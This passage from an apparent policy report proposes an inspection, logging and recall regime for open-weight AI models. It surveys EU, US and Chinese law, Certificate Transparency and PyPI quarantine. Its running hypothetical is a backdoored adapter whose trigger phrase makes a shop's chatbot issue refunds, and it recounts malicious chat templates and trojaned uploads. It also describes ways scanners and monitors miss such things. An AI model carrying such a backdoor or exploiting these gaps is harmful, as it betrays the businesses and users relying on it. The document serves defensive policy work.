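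The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission admits in its guidelines that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

### Other European rules

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software, comes closest to imposing a legal duty to inspect a downloaded model. It requires manufacturers to check the components they build in, including open-source ones. If the furniture company sold a talking lamp that ran the hobbyist's model, it would have to take reasonable care that the model didn't make the lamp insecure. The Act generally doesn't cover a chat window on a shop's website. It is also unclear whether a file of weights counts as software, which the Act defines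 as computer code.

The freelancer and the hobbyist would probably have no obligations under this law, because it exempts open-source software that its makers don't profit from. Hosting other people's files doesn't make a hub a manufacturer. The Act has a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations that support open-source software over the long term without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. Hugging Face might be the steward of a loading library it maintains, such as Diffusers, but that wouldn't make it responsible for the models people load with it.

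The Digital Services Act deals with hubs more directly. Any company that hosts content for others in the EU must give people a way to report illegal content and must act on the reports. It can become liable if it knowingly leaves illegal content online. But the Act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Under European law, then, a hub has to respond to what other people discover, which is largely what happened in the attacks of 2026.

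Under the same law, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, so fear of liability is a weaker excuse for not looking. The law helps less with backdoors, because a backdoored model isn't necessarily illegal content. One that installs a trojan probably is in any EU country, but one that covertly recommends a competitor's products may not be, and a hub could reasonably leave it online.

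The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites this as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to outside verification. However, the auditors check whether the platform follows the Act and don't test the files it hosts.

### American rules

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the law requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third-party auditor every year.

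Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents it needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

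So someone will soon be both paid and required to inspect independently, but the audit duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model behind the retailer's chat window was trained with less than 1% of that many operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, and cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

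The auditor also examines the company more than the model. It checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for preventing catastrophes. A catastrophe is defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A shop's unwanted refunds fall far below that threshold. An auditor could approve the developer's procedures without testing the weights for a backdoor, and it wouldn't examine a compressed copy made by a third party.

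The engrossed text is somewhat unclear about whether people who modify very large models are frontier developers. It counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so someone who slightly altered a model above the threshold might qualify. That person would have to publish some basic information and report serious incidents, but would need an audit only if they met the same $500 million revenue requirement.

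New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of developer, but neither it nor California's earlier safety law requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws also explicitly rule out private lawsuits under the acts, so users can't enforce them themselves.

California has since tried to improve the supply of auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither appears to require anyone to commission an audit. The measures might help a retailer who wants an inspection find a qualified inspector more easily, but they don't give the retailer a better reason to pay for one.

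Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies' promises have no legal force, and the people who alter and re-upload their models haven't promised anything.

### Chinese rules

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under rules from 2023, such a company must use training data and base models from lawful sources, which gives a Chinese retailer some reason to ask where its model came from. The rules don't cover research and development that doesn't reach the public, so they probably don't cover someone who only uploads an adapter.

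China's Cybersecurity Law forbids spreading malicious programs. It also requires services that offer software for download to stop distributing malware they know about and to report it. If that requirement covers model hubs, ModelScope had a legal reason to remove the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models once people complained. As in Europe, a hub's firmest duty begins when it learns of an attack.

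### Whether small modifiers fall through the gaps

People who make small changes to models generally escape these duties. The freelancer is far below the AI Act's one-third threshold. Someone who re-uploads an unchanged model probably escapes too, because the duties apply when a model first becomes available in the EU. The American laws cover almost no one on a hub, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who give their work away.

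Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible when a modification is below the threshold. On that reading someone is always responsible, but oddly it may be a developer who has never heard of the hobbyist and can't document what he did. Orrick also suggests an exception for someone who markets the modified model under their own name or trademark, as the hobbyist arguably did. But the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and uploading files as a hobby probably isn't one.

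Deliberately uploading a trojan is a crime in many countries, whatever the file format, and a hub has to deal with it after a report. But nobody has to examine the freelancer's adapter before it causes harm.

Closing this gap in the AI Act by extending developers' basic duties to everyone further down the chain would add paperwork but hardly any inspection, because those duties don't include looking for backdoors. If the freelancer counted as a provider, she would qualify for the open-source exemption and would have to produce only a copyright policy and a summary of her own training data, neither of which would reveal the refund trick.

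These rules were designed for few models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the EU's 10²³ threshold, with another 126 that might be. Hugging Face alone hosts over three million models. Many of those are derived from the 201, so the Act covers the original models but leaves out nearly all later modifications.

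### The case for leaving open models lightly regulated

Much of this gap is deliberate. The Commission says in its FAQ that it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. Illinois legislators made a similar choice. The findings of a separate Illinois bill state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may be needed then.

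The strongest practical argument against requiring every publisher to comply is the number of harmless models the rule would cover. By November, people had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. If each publisher had to spend ten hours on compliance, this one family of models would take 1.7 million hours, or more than 900 people working full time for a year. Most hobbyists would stop publishing. Attackers would continue, because a filing requirement won't deter someone who uploads a trojan under a false name.

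Openness also makes inspection possible, because outsiders need a model's weights to test it for backdoors. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, adds that open models let independent researchers study AI systems directly and give schools, start-ups and governments tools they otherwise couldn't get. If regulation made developers keep their weights private, outsiders could inspect less than they can now.

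Strict rules for hubs might push models to places with no scanning. Hugging Face argued in its 2024 submission that a well-run platform can add warnings, restrict access to a model or remove it. These measures don't work when people share models directly through file-sharing networks. Hugging Face benefits from this argument, but it is still a good one, because a hub that removes a trojan two days after a report is much better than a network where nobody can remove anything.

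The known damage from malicious models has also been small so far. That is a weak basis for regulating millions of people, although inspectors may be missing many attacks.

The EU also justifies exempting open models from documentation with a weaker argument, that publishing a model's weights, design and instructions for use makes it highly transparent. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. Nor can anyone find a backdoor by reading the weights. The exemption therefore removes the developer's duty to explain the model to the companies that build on it, even though they may have no contact with the developer and no other way to ask.

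Light regulation also means relying on developers' own judgment. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss behave maliciously before deciding that it was safe enough to release. OpenAI made this decision under its own rules, without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

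The case for light regulation is convincing for freelancers and hobbyists, because they have no money, their models are mostly harmless, and the duties in question wouldn't reveal a backdoor anyway. The same case is much less convincing for leaving the most popular models without independent inspection. The 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face account for about half of all downloads, and inspecting each of them once, at $5,000 per model, would cost $1 million.

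## The technical requirements of a working regime

Most of the tools for inspecting popular models already exist, but they don't work together. Hubs don't share their inspection results with each other, hardly anyone checks signatures, and people who have already downloaded a model aren't told when it is taken down. Engineers have dealt with similar problems in the certificates that identify websites and in the main registry for Python packages.

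### Certificate Transparency

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which a certificate authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the domain name. Browsers trust many authorities, and each can issue a certificate for any name. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack led to Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates on public record.

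Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it. The authority copies these promises into the final certificate. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Google's browser rejects a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. At least two different organisations must run those logs.

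Each log is a tree of hashes, the structure that Sharif proposes for lists of training documents. Operators can only add entries. If an operator altered an old entry, the hash at the top of the tree would no longer be consistent with earlier top hashes that other people had saved. Proving that an entry is present takes little data, just 24 hashes (768 bytes) in a log of ten million entries.

Anyone can run a monitor, a program that reads the logs and reports new certificates for a given name. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot one it didn't order. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) explains that the system doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but lets others detect it as long as the log operators don't collude with the authority. A dishonest operator could sign a promise to log a certificate and never add it, and a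 monitor that only reads the log would miss that certificate.

According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Google applied the requirement in 2015 to the certificates that involve the most identity checks and extended it to the rest in April 2018. Since June 2026, the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log a draft of each certificate before issuing it.

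Public logs are useful only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina recorded them in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs its own log monitor, noticed them only in September 2025, after outsiders had reported them. The monitor didn't send alerts for numeric addresses, and Cloudflare had left alerts off for some of its names because there were too many to review. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports.

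Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because, unlike browsers, most programs that use this service don't require logging.

Monitors can be unreliable too. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which popular monitors left out 12.6% to 52.3% of the relevant certificates. The paper's own comparison of six monitors found 14 possible faults. One monitor treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false Facebook certificate from it by writing the name as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

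### Publishing and quarantine on PyPI

PyPI, the Python package registry, has made secure publishing easier than the less secure alternative. Its trusted publishing system lets automated build systems upload packages without a stored access token. Hugging Face added a similar feature in June. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, and that it accounted for over 20% of uploads to PyPI in the past year.

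About 17% of uploads included an attestation, whereas only 0.2% had any signature in 2023. The figures count different kinds of signature, but the increase is still large, and default settings probably explain much of it. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard upload tool on GitHub produce attestations automatically.

PyPI can also quarantine a package, which stops people from installing it while administrators investigate. Any logged-in user can report malware, and selected security researchers have a faster channel. In 2024, PyPI was still working out how many reports, and from whom, should trigger an automatic quarantine (PyPI, 2024).

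In March 2026, attackers uploaded credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to PyPI. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and between 40% and 50% of installations were fetching the newest version. According to PyPI (2026), the first report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later. When the same attackers altered another package, telnyx, reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered a quarantine. According to Akamai (2026), the company behind telnyx then switched to trusted publishing.

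PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. It did this with one full-time safety engineer and a handful of volunteers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. These times start when somebody reports a package, so they don't include how long the malware went unnoticed.

### How models differ from certificates and packages

A log of models would help most against impersonation. OpenAI knows which models it has released, so it could watch the log for others that use its name. A log would help less against backdoors, because nobody has a similar list of them. It can record who tested a model and what they found, but it can't improve the tests.

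Models also contain copies of the models they were built from. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the compromised version. But these packages normally fetch LiteLLM from PyPI when someone installs them, so the quarantine protected new users of all 2,337. The hobbyist's merged model, however, already contains the freelancer's adapter, so deleting the adapter from the hub would not change his model or remove any refund trick.

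Models are also harder to repair than software packages. A programmer can delete the malicious lines from a package and release a clean version the same day, but nobody can reliably remove a backdoor from a model's weights, so the hobbyist would have to rebuild his model without the adapter. A regime for models therefore needs accurate records of what each model was built from and a way to reach the people who run models built from a compromised one.

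### From upload to a public result

Suppose that the freelancer publishes her adapter under such a regime, the hobbyist merges and compresses it, and the retailer loads the result.

| Step | What exists | What is missing | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher identity | Hub accounts and login services | A link from the account to something users can check elsewhere | Someone uploads a doctored adapter under a similar name |
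| Signature on the whole folder | The OMS standard and tool | Signing by default | An intruder edits the chat template unnoticed |
| Declared parents | An optional field for a name | A required field with exact hashes | A recall never reaches the hobbyist's model |
| Scan of every file | Scanners for malware and pickle files | Template checks, and a separate label for files no scanner can read | A script in the folder steals passwords |
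| Deeper tests above a risk threshold | Research tools | Tests that work on many kinds of backdoor | The refund trick spreads to thousands of shops |
| Signed inspection result | General formats for attestations | An agreed format for model tests | The publisher shows an old certificate for an altered model |
| Public log of results | Sigstore's log of signatures | A log that includes failed inspections | The publisher hides every result but the best |
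| Check at loading | The OMS tool and a proposal for KServe | Checks that are on by default | The retailer runs whatever files arrive |
| New inspection after a change | Hub scans of new uploads | Results that lapse when a file changes | The freelancer adds the trick after passing |
| Notice to users of derived models | Takedowns by individual hubs | A searchable family tree and a way to deliver the notice | The hobbyist's copy keeps giving refunds |

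Publishers wouldn't have to reveal their legal names. A freelancer could link her account to her business website, and a hobbyist could keep his pseudonym as long as users could tell that the same person had signed his earlier models. Under this system, the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found under the account name Open-OSS would have had no link to OpenAI's domain. Hubs could also flag new projects whose names closely resemble existing ones, as PyPI does.

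Every upload would get the cheap automatic scans, but only models with at least several hundred business users would get the expensive tests. Download counts are a rough substitute for the number of users, and a hub should add in the downloads of a model's descendants. For example, the freelancer's adapter might have only 40 downloads of its own, while the hobbyist's merged version, which descends from it, has 50,000.

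Attackers can fake downloads, as they probably did for the Privacy Filter, and could make inspectors waste money on harmless models. A threshold based on past downloads also comes too late for people who download a model on its first day. The hub could reduce this problem by testing a model before putting it on the trending list.

Inspectors could use a format that separates different kinds of claim. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes signed claims about which files make up a model, how it was made, and what properties it has, such as a test score. People other than the publisher can add claims, so an inspector could add a result as a claim about properties. That claim would list the tests used, their known error rates, the date, and the hash of each file the result depends on. For an adapter, it would also have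 to name the exact base model, because the same adapter might behave differently on another release.

The log has to include failures, because publishers could otherwise shop around. Suppose that five inspectors each miss 12% of simple backdoors and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes a backdoored model is

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

The publisher could then show users only that pass. To prevent this, inspectors could log the start of each inspection, as certificate authorities log a draft before issuing a certificate. Everyone could then see when an inspection began but never produced a result. If an inspector found something dangerous, it could log only the hash of its report at first and publish the details after the hub had removed the model.

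Capacity shouldn't be an obstacle. Certificate logs took in about 15 million new records a day in 2022, according to Sun and colleagues. Hugging Face has recently been adding about 2,800 models a day, which would produce 28,000 records a day even at ten records per model.

Reliability is a bigger concern. Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on encryption, points out that authorities can't issue certificates if too few logs are working. A hub could avoid a similar stoppage by publishing models immediately and marking them as uninspected until the log entry appears. Logs can also close. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs and use a newer design. Certificates expire, but people may run a model for many years, so somebody would have to archive a closed log of inspection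 results.

### Loading and changing a model

Certificate Transparency works because browsers enforce it and users don't have to do anything. Models need the same kind of automatic check in the software that loads them, and CoSAI recommends running it as close as possible to the moment of use. The retailer's server would load the hobbyist's model only if

- the files match the hashes he signed,
- an inspector the retailer trusts has passed those exact files,
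- the log contains that result, and
- neither the model nor any of its declared parents has been withdrawn.

The hobbyist could include the proof from the log in his folder, so the server wouldn't have to ask the log's operator about the model, which would reveal what the shop is running. To check for withdrawals, the server could download a complete list of them every day. A list of 100,000 hashes takes up only 3.2 megabytes.

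The designers would have to decide what happens if a server can't get a fresh list. Chrome receives a new list of approved logs daily, and it stops enforcing the logging rule if its copy is more than 70 days old. This keeps the web working, but an attacker who can block updates for long enough can turn the protection off. A shop might accept a warning about an outdated list, while a bank might prefer its server to refuse to load the model.

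Changing a file changes its hash, so any old result that depends on that file automatically stops applying. When Mir2k added malicious instructions to its chat templates in November, servers that checked the hashes would have treated the models as uninspected. Each result lists only the files it depends on, so a changed template should trigger a new search for backdoors, but a corrected spelling mistake in the README needn't. Inspectors should also repeat some tests on unchanged models when better tools become available.

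The main difficulty is that many programs load models. Certificate Transparency needed only a few browser makers to agree, but for models the check would have to go into Transformers, llama.cpp, Ollama and many others, and users can modify most of these programs to skip it.

### Recalling the adapter

Three months later, a researcher discovers the phrase that triggers the refund. An inspector repeats the test and logs a signed notice withdrawing the adapter. A program then searches the log for models that list the adapter's hash as a parent, and for those models' descendants, and finds the hobbyist's model.

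Merging or compression may have weakened the backdoor, so the notice should at first mark the hobbyist's model only as suspect. The inspector now knows the trigger, so checking the model only requires typing it in. Finding the backdoor might have cost thousands of dollars, but testing several hundred descendants for it would cost very little. If the trigger still works, the inspector withdraws the hobbyist's model too, and the retailer's server raises an alarm the next time it fetches the list. A descendant that passes could still have the backdoor under a slightly different trigger, so its users should also be told that the parent was withdrawn.

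I don't think any existing system covers all of this.

 Sharif's draft includes public notices for withdrawn signing keys, but none for models derived from a bad parent.

The search also depends on every link in the chain being recorded. If 80% of publishers correctly declare their model's parents, a recall would reach 80% of an adapter's direct descendants, 64% of models two steps away (0.8²) and 51% three steps away (0.8³). Tests that compare weights could recover some of the missing links.

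A false recall could do a lot of damage because it would affect every descendant of the model at once. A competitor might report a popular model just to get it suspended. A report of a backdoor should therefore include the trigger, so that others can repeat the test, and a suspension should be easy to reverse.

### Copies on other hubs and private servers

Recalls are hardest when copies have left the original hub. Other hubs could compare their files with the shared list of withdrawn hashes, but a copy with one changed byte would pass this check. The Android malware on Hugging Face came back under a new name with the same underlying code, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign*.

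Comparing weights is more robust. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model, so checking 2,800 new models a day would require 93 hours of computing, or about four machines running constantly. This would find altered copies of a withdrawn base model but would often miss a withdrawn adapter that someone had merged and compressed. A hub that knew the trigger could try it on every new model with the same base, but it would have to run each model.

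No hub can reach private copies. If the retailer trains the hobbyist's model further on its own server, the new file's hash will not appear in any public log. The loading software could still connect the file to the withdrawn adapter if it carried a signed list of its ancestors. That would protect honest users who kept the list, but anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could remove the list.

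Software that loads models could refuse every file without such a list, but companies would then need a way to run their own private models. Google Chrome already has a similar exception, since its rules for authorities don't apply to those that a company runs only for its internal sites. A company could likewise sign its private models and set its servers to accept that signature. The scheme wouldn't protect people who share a model on a memory stick and load it with software that checks nothing.

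### Measuring whether the regime works

Five measures would show whether the regime was working. Existing figures give only a rough idea of the starting point.

| Measure | Calculation | Nearest existing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Downloads of versions with a current inspection result ÷ all downloads | Inspecting the top 200 models would cover about 50% |
| Miss rate | Planted test files that inspectors failed to flag ÷ all planted test files | Hugging Face labelled two of seven malicious files "safe" and never finished scanning a third |
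| False-alarm rate | Harmless files flagged ÷ all harmless files | 0.7% for DITTO and 25% to 29% for PickleScan |
| Time to detection | Time from upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes for LiteLLM, and often days for the model attacks of 2026 |
| Share of downloads verified | Downloads that the loading software checked ÷ all downloads | No count, but none of the 195 common code patterns included a check |

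An inspection regime should measure its coverage by downloads, because a count of models would be misleading. The top 200 models are only about 0.006% of those on Hugging Face. The regime should also distinguish models that had only a quick scan from those that had the deeper tests.

To measure the miss rate, a separate team would plant files that imitate attacks without doing harm. One might contact a server that the team owns, and another might contain a backdoor that makes a model name a colour. The team would need the hub's permission, and the inspectors shouldn't know which files are tests. If inspectors caught all 300 planted files of one kind, the true miss rate for that kind of attack would probably be below 1%. Each kind needs its own figure, because a good average could hide a scanner's failure to catch any malicious templates. The team could log a hash of its list of planted files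 in advance, so that it couldn't later leave out the ones inspectors missed.

The miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flags every file has a miss rate of zero. Reviewers can estimate false alarms by checking a random sample of flagged files by hand and by planting unusual but harmless files.

Planted files also measure time to detection more fairly than past attacks do, because the team knows when it uploaded each file and can count those still undetected. The time from report to removal needs a separate figure, like the chart PyPI (2024) published of its own responses. One removal took just over four days because the report arrived over a holiday weekend.

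The share of downloads verified is the hardest to measure, because a hub can record that someone downloaded a model but not whether their software checked it. Programs that load models could send back anonymous counts of these checks, although some users would switch this off. The figure would exclude private copies, so even 100% would describe only downloads from public hubs.

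## The institutional requirements of a working regime

The tests, the log and the list of withdrawn models need people to run them and rules for those people to follow. Suppose an inspector reports that the freelancer's adapter contains the refund trick, and the freelancer disputes this. Someone has to decide whether the adapter stays online during the dispute. If another inspector had passed the same adapter a month earlier, the retailer will also want to know who pays for the refunds.

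A law or an agreement that sets up regular inspections has to settle

- who inspects,
- who selects and pays the inspector,
- what the inspector may see,
- who accredits inspectors, which means confirming that they are competent,
- what they must publish,
- who can order a model's removal, and
- who is liable if an inspector misses a fault.

Who selects and pays the inspector probably matters most, since some of the worst failures of inspection in other industries began there.

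### Lessons from accounting, aircraft and electrical goods

Companies hire accountants to audit their books, and investors rely on the result. As Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, American legislators created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. But companies still pay their own auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised checklist-style audits that could miss larger problems.

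Boeing shows what can happen when a company inspects its own products. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft parts on its behalf, and they certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX. One of these planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this work felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A hub that inspects the models it hosts has a similar conflict of interest, although a bad model usually does far less harm.

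Product testing has a better record. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an independent testing organisation, certifies products from toys to electronics, and its mark appears on 22 billion of them a year. In the EU, manufacturers can test many products themselves, but they must keep the evidence and accept legal responsibility. High-risk products also need approval from an accredited outside laboratory. Authorities spot-check goods on sale and can order recalls. Brundage and colleagues point out that retailers and insurers created some of the demand for testing, but that full participation often required a law.

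Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, is probably the closest existing regime to the inspection of models. Governments license private laboratories and issue certificates based on their reports, and about 30 countries recognise one another's certificates up to a certain level. Makers normally choose and pay the laboratory, so they can look for a lenient one. An evaluation can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the certificate covers only one version of the product. This process wouldn't work for a hobbyist who updates a model every few weeks.

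### What people have proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for independent AI audits. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported its launch in January. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute will develop standards and run pilot audits but does not plan to become a large-scale auditor.

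Under the plan, an oversight board modelled on the PCAOB would accredit AI auditors, check their work and expel bad ones. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, depending on how much the auditor had verified rather than taken on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can do yet. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed.

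The plan by Brundage and colleagues covers only developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, so it wouldn't reach freelancers or hobbyists. Much of it deals with getting auditors into companies that keep their weights and training methods secret. Access is less of a problem for an inspector of public models, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are easier to expand when they don't require confidential information. Their contributors include employees of UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, both of which could gain business from compulsory audits.

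Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, propose a Model Artifact Trust Standard. It would require a record of the training data's sources, a full list of the software and weights involved, hashes of the weights, the fine-tuning history, and results from tests for hidden triggers. They also want hubs to sign models by default and keep a permanent log of changes, the EU to extend its Cyber Resilience Act to cover models explicitly, and researchers and companies to report new attacks to a shared network.

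Verma and Patel work for Trend Micro, which sells a security product that their article recommends. Their list is still a good guide to what an inspector should ask for, but it is less useful for deciding who the inspector should be, because a publisher could fill in all five records without anyone checking them.

Semgrep wants outsiders to examine how developers collect and filter their data and train their models. This would be a huge job for a large base model, but a freelancer with a few thousand training examples could hand them over in minutes. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for releasing more capable models, and suggest developers might eventually offer some weights only to verified users. They worry mainly about misuse of powerful models, so a small customer-service model with a hidden refund trick would probably get little attention under their scheme.

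Joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), puts more of the work on the companies that run the models. It advises them to verify a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record the model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature. This is sensible advice for a bank with a security team, but every business that uses a hobbyist's model would have to repeat the same tests.

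California's SB 813 and AB 1405 leave audits voluntary but regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state, which should open its registry in 2027. They may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, and the state can remove them from the registry for breaking the rules.

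These rules would also be good for inspectors of models, but the laws cover only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A search for backdoors in a hobbyist's model file probably wouldn't count as such an audit.

### Four ways to organise inspection

The table describes a plausible version of each arrangement. Lawmakers could mix the features differently.

| Decision | Hub, with an outside audit | Accredited private inspectors | Public laboratory | Levy-funded non-profit |
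|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The hub's staff and scanners | Licensed companies | Government scientists | Its own staff or companies it hires |
| Who selects and pays | The hub | The publisher or a business user | The government, with taxes | The non-profit, with compulsory fees from industry |
| Access | All uploads and account records | Public files and whatever the client provides | Public files and whatever the law lets it demand | Public files and hub records, under the terms of the levy |
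| Who accredits | An oversight board approves the outside auditor | An oversight board | A national accreditation body | An oversight board separate from the non-profit |
| What it publishes | Error rates and the auditor's report | Every result, including failures | Every result, except security secrets | Every result, and its own accounts |
| Who orders removal | The hub | The hub, after a report | A regulator | The hub, under a contract that allows appeals |
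| Who is liable for a missed fault | The hub, if it was careless | The inspector, if it was careless | The government, where the law allows claims | The non-profit, up to an insured limit |
| Main weakness | The hub judges its own customers | Inspectors compete to please clients | Other countries may distrust it | Large payers may gain control |

Inspection by the hub would be the quickest to start. The hub already scans uploads, and it could hold a file back before anyone downloads it. It also has the account records that show whether one person is behind several malicious repositories. An outside auditor could plant test files and publish how many the hub missed.

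But the hub would still decide which models to examine closely and what to do about them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left plenty of similar ones online. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety filters removed. The case suggests that a hub may apply its own rules unevenly, although these models don't necessarily contain hidden faults. Nvidia's ownership would create another conflict of interest.

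Private inspectors can expand as demand grows, as product-testing laboratories have done. They would suit a developer that wants a certificate for its business customers. But nobody would hire one to examine a hobbyist's model, and a publisher who did hire one could pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and AI companies. These measures would help, but inspectors would still want their clients to hire them again.

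A public laboratory doesn't depend on clients. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can build a serious one. But many agencies can't match private salaries, and a minister might pressure the laboratory when it examines a model from an important national company. A public laboratory could be especially useful for repeating a sample of other inspectors' tests. Food regulators similarly take random samples along the supply chain instead of relying on a dairy's own results.

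The levy-funded non-profit is the only private arrangement of the four that deals directly with the funding problem. Hubs, large developers and companies that earn money from open models would pay a fee, and the non-profit would decide which models to test. A publisher couldn't choose the inspector or withhold payment after a bad report. Making the fee compulsory would require a law, or at least a contract between the main hubs and their commercial customers.

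Large payers could still gain too much influence. Brundage and colleagues want most of an oversight board's funding and membership spread widely enough that neither the industry nor one government can capture the board, and the same rule would suit the non-profit. AVERI's example shows how hard it is to avoid every tie to the industry. Brundage reports that no donor provides most of AVERI's money, but its donors include employees of leading AI companies, and five companies have offered it free use of their models.

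A combination would probably work best. The hub would scan every upload, the non-profit would assign popular models to accredited companies at random, and a public laboratory would repeat some of the tests. That way neither the publisher nor the hub would choose the inspector. The non-profit shouldn't accredit the companies it hires, because it would then have to admit its own mistake whenever it expelled one.

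The argument for this combination rests mainly on how other arrangements have failed. Brundage and colleagues list levies, insurers and regulator-run funds as alternatives to payment by the audited company, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence about how well they work.

### Removal and liability

The power to remove a model should depend on how certain and how urgent the danger is. If a file steals passwords when someone loads it, the hub should quarantine it at once and hear the publisher's appeal afterwards. If an inspector reports a backdoor, the hub can wait the few minutes it takes a second inspector to try the trigger. The publisher should have a fixed time to correct factual errors in the inspection report, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies. A regulator or a court needs the power to order a removal if the hub refuses.

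Liability is harder to arrange, because even a careful inspector will miss some backdoors. Suppose that 295 models in a million contain one, that the inspector misses 12% of them, and that each missed backdoor costs 2,000 businesses $50,000 each. The average cost of the inspector's misses is then

0.000295 × 0.12 × 2,000 × $50,000 ≈ $3,500

for each model it tests. An inspector who charged $5,000 and had to cover all these losses would need to raise its price by about 70%, and one bad case could cost it $100 million. Few companies would take the job.

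It makes more sense to hold inspectors liable for carelessness or dishonesty, such as reporting a test they never ran, than for every fault they miss. Anyone who planted a backdoor would still be liable for the damage but may be impossible to find, so the retailer might need insurance.

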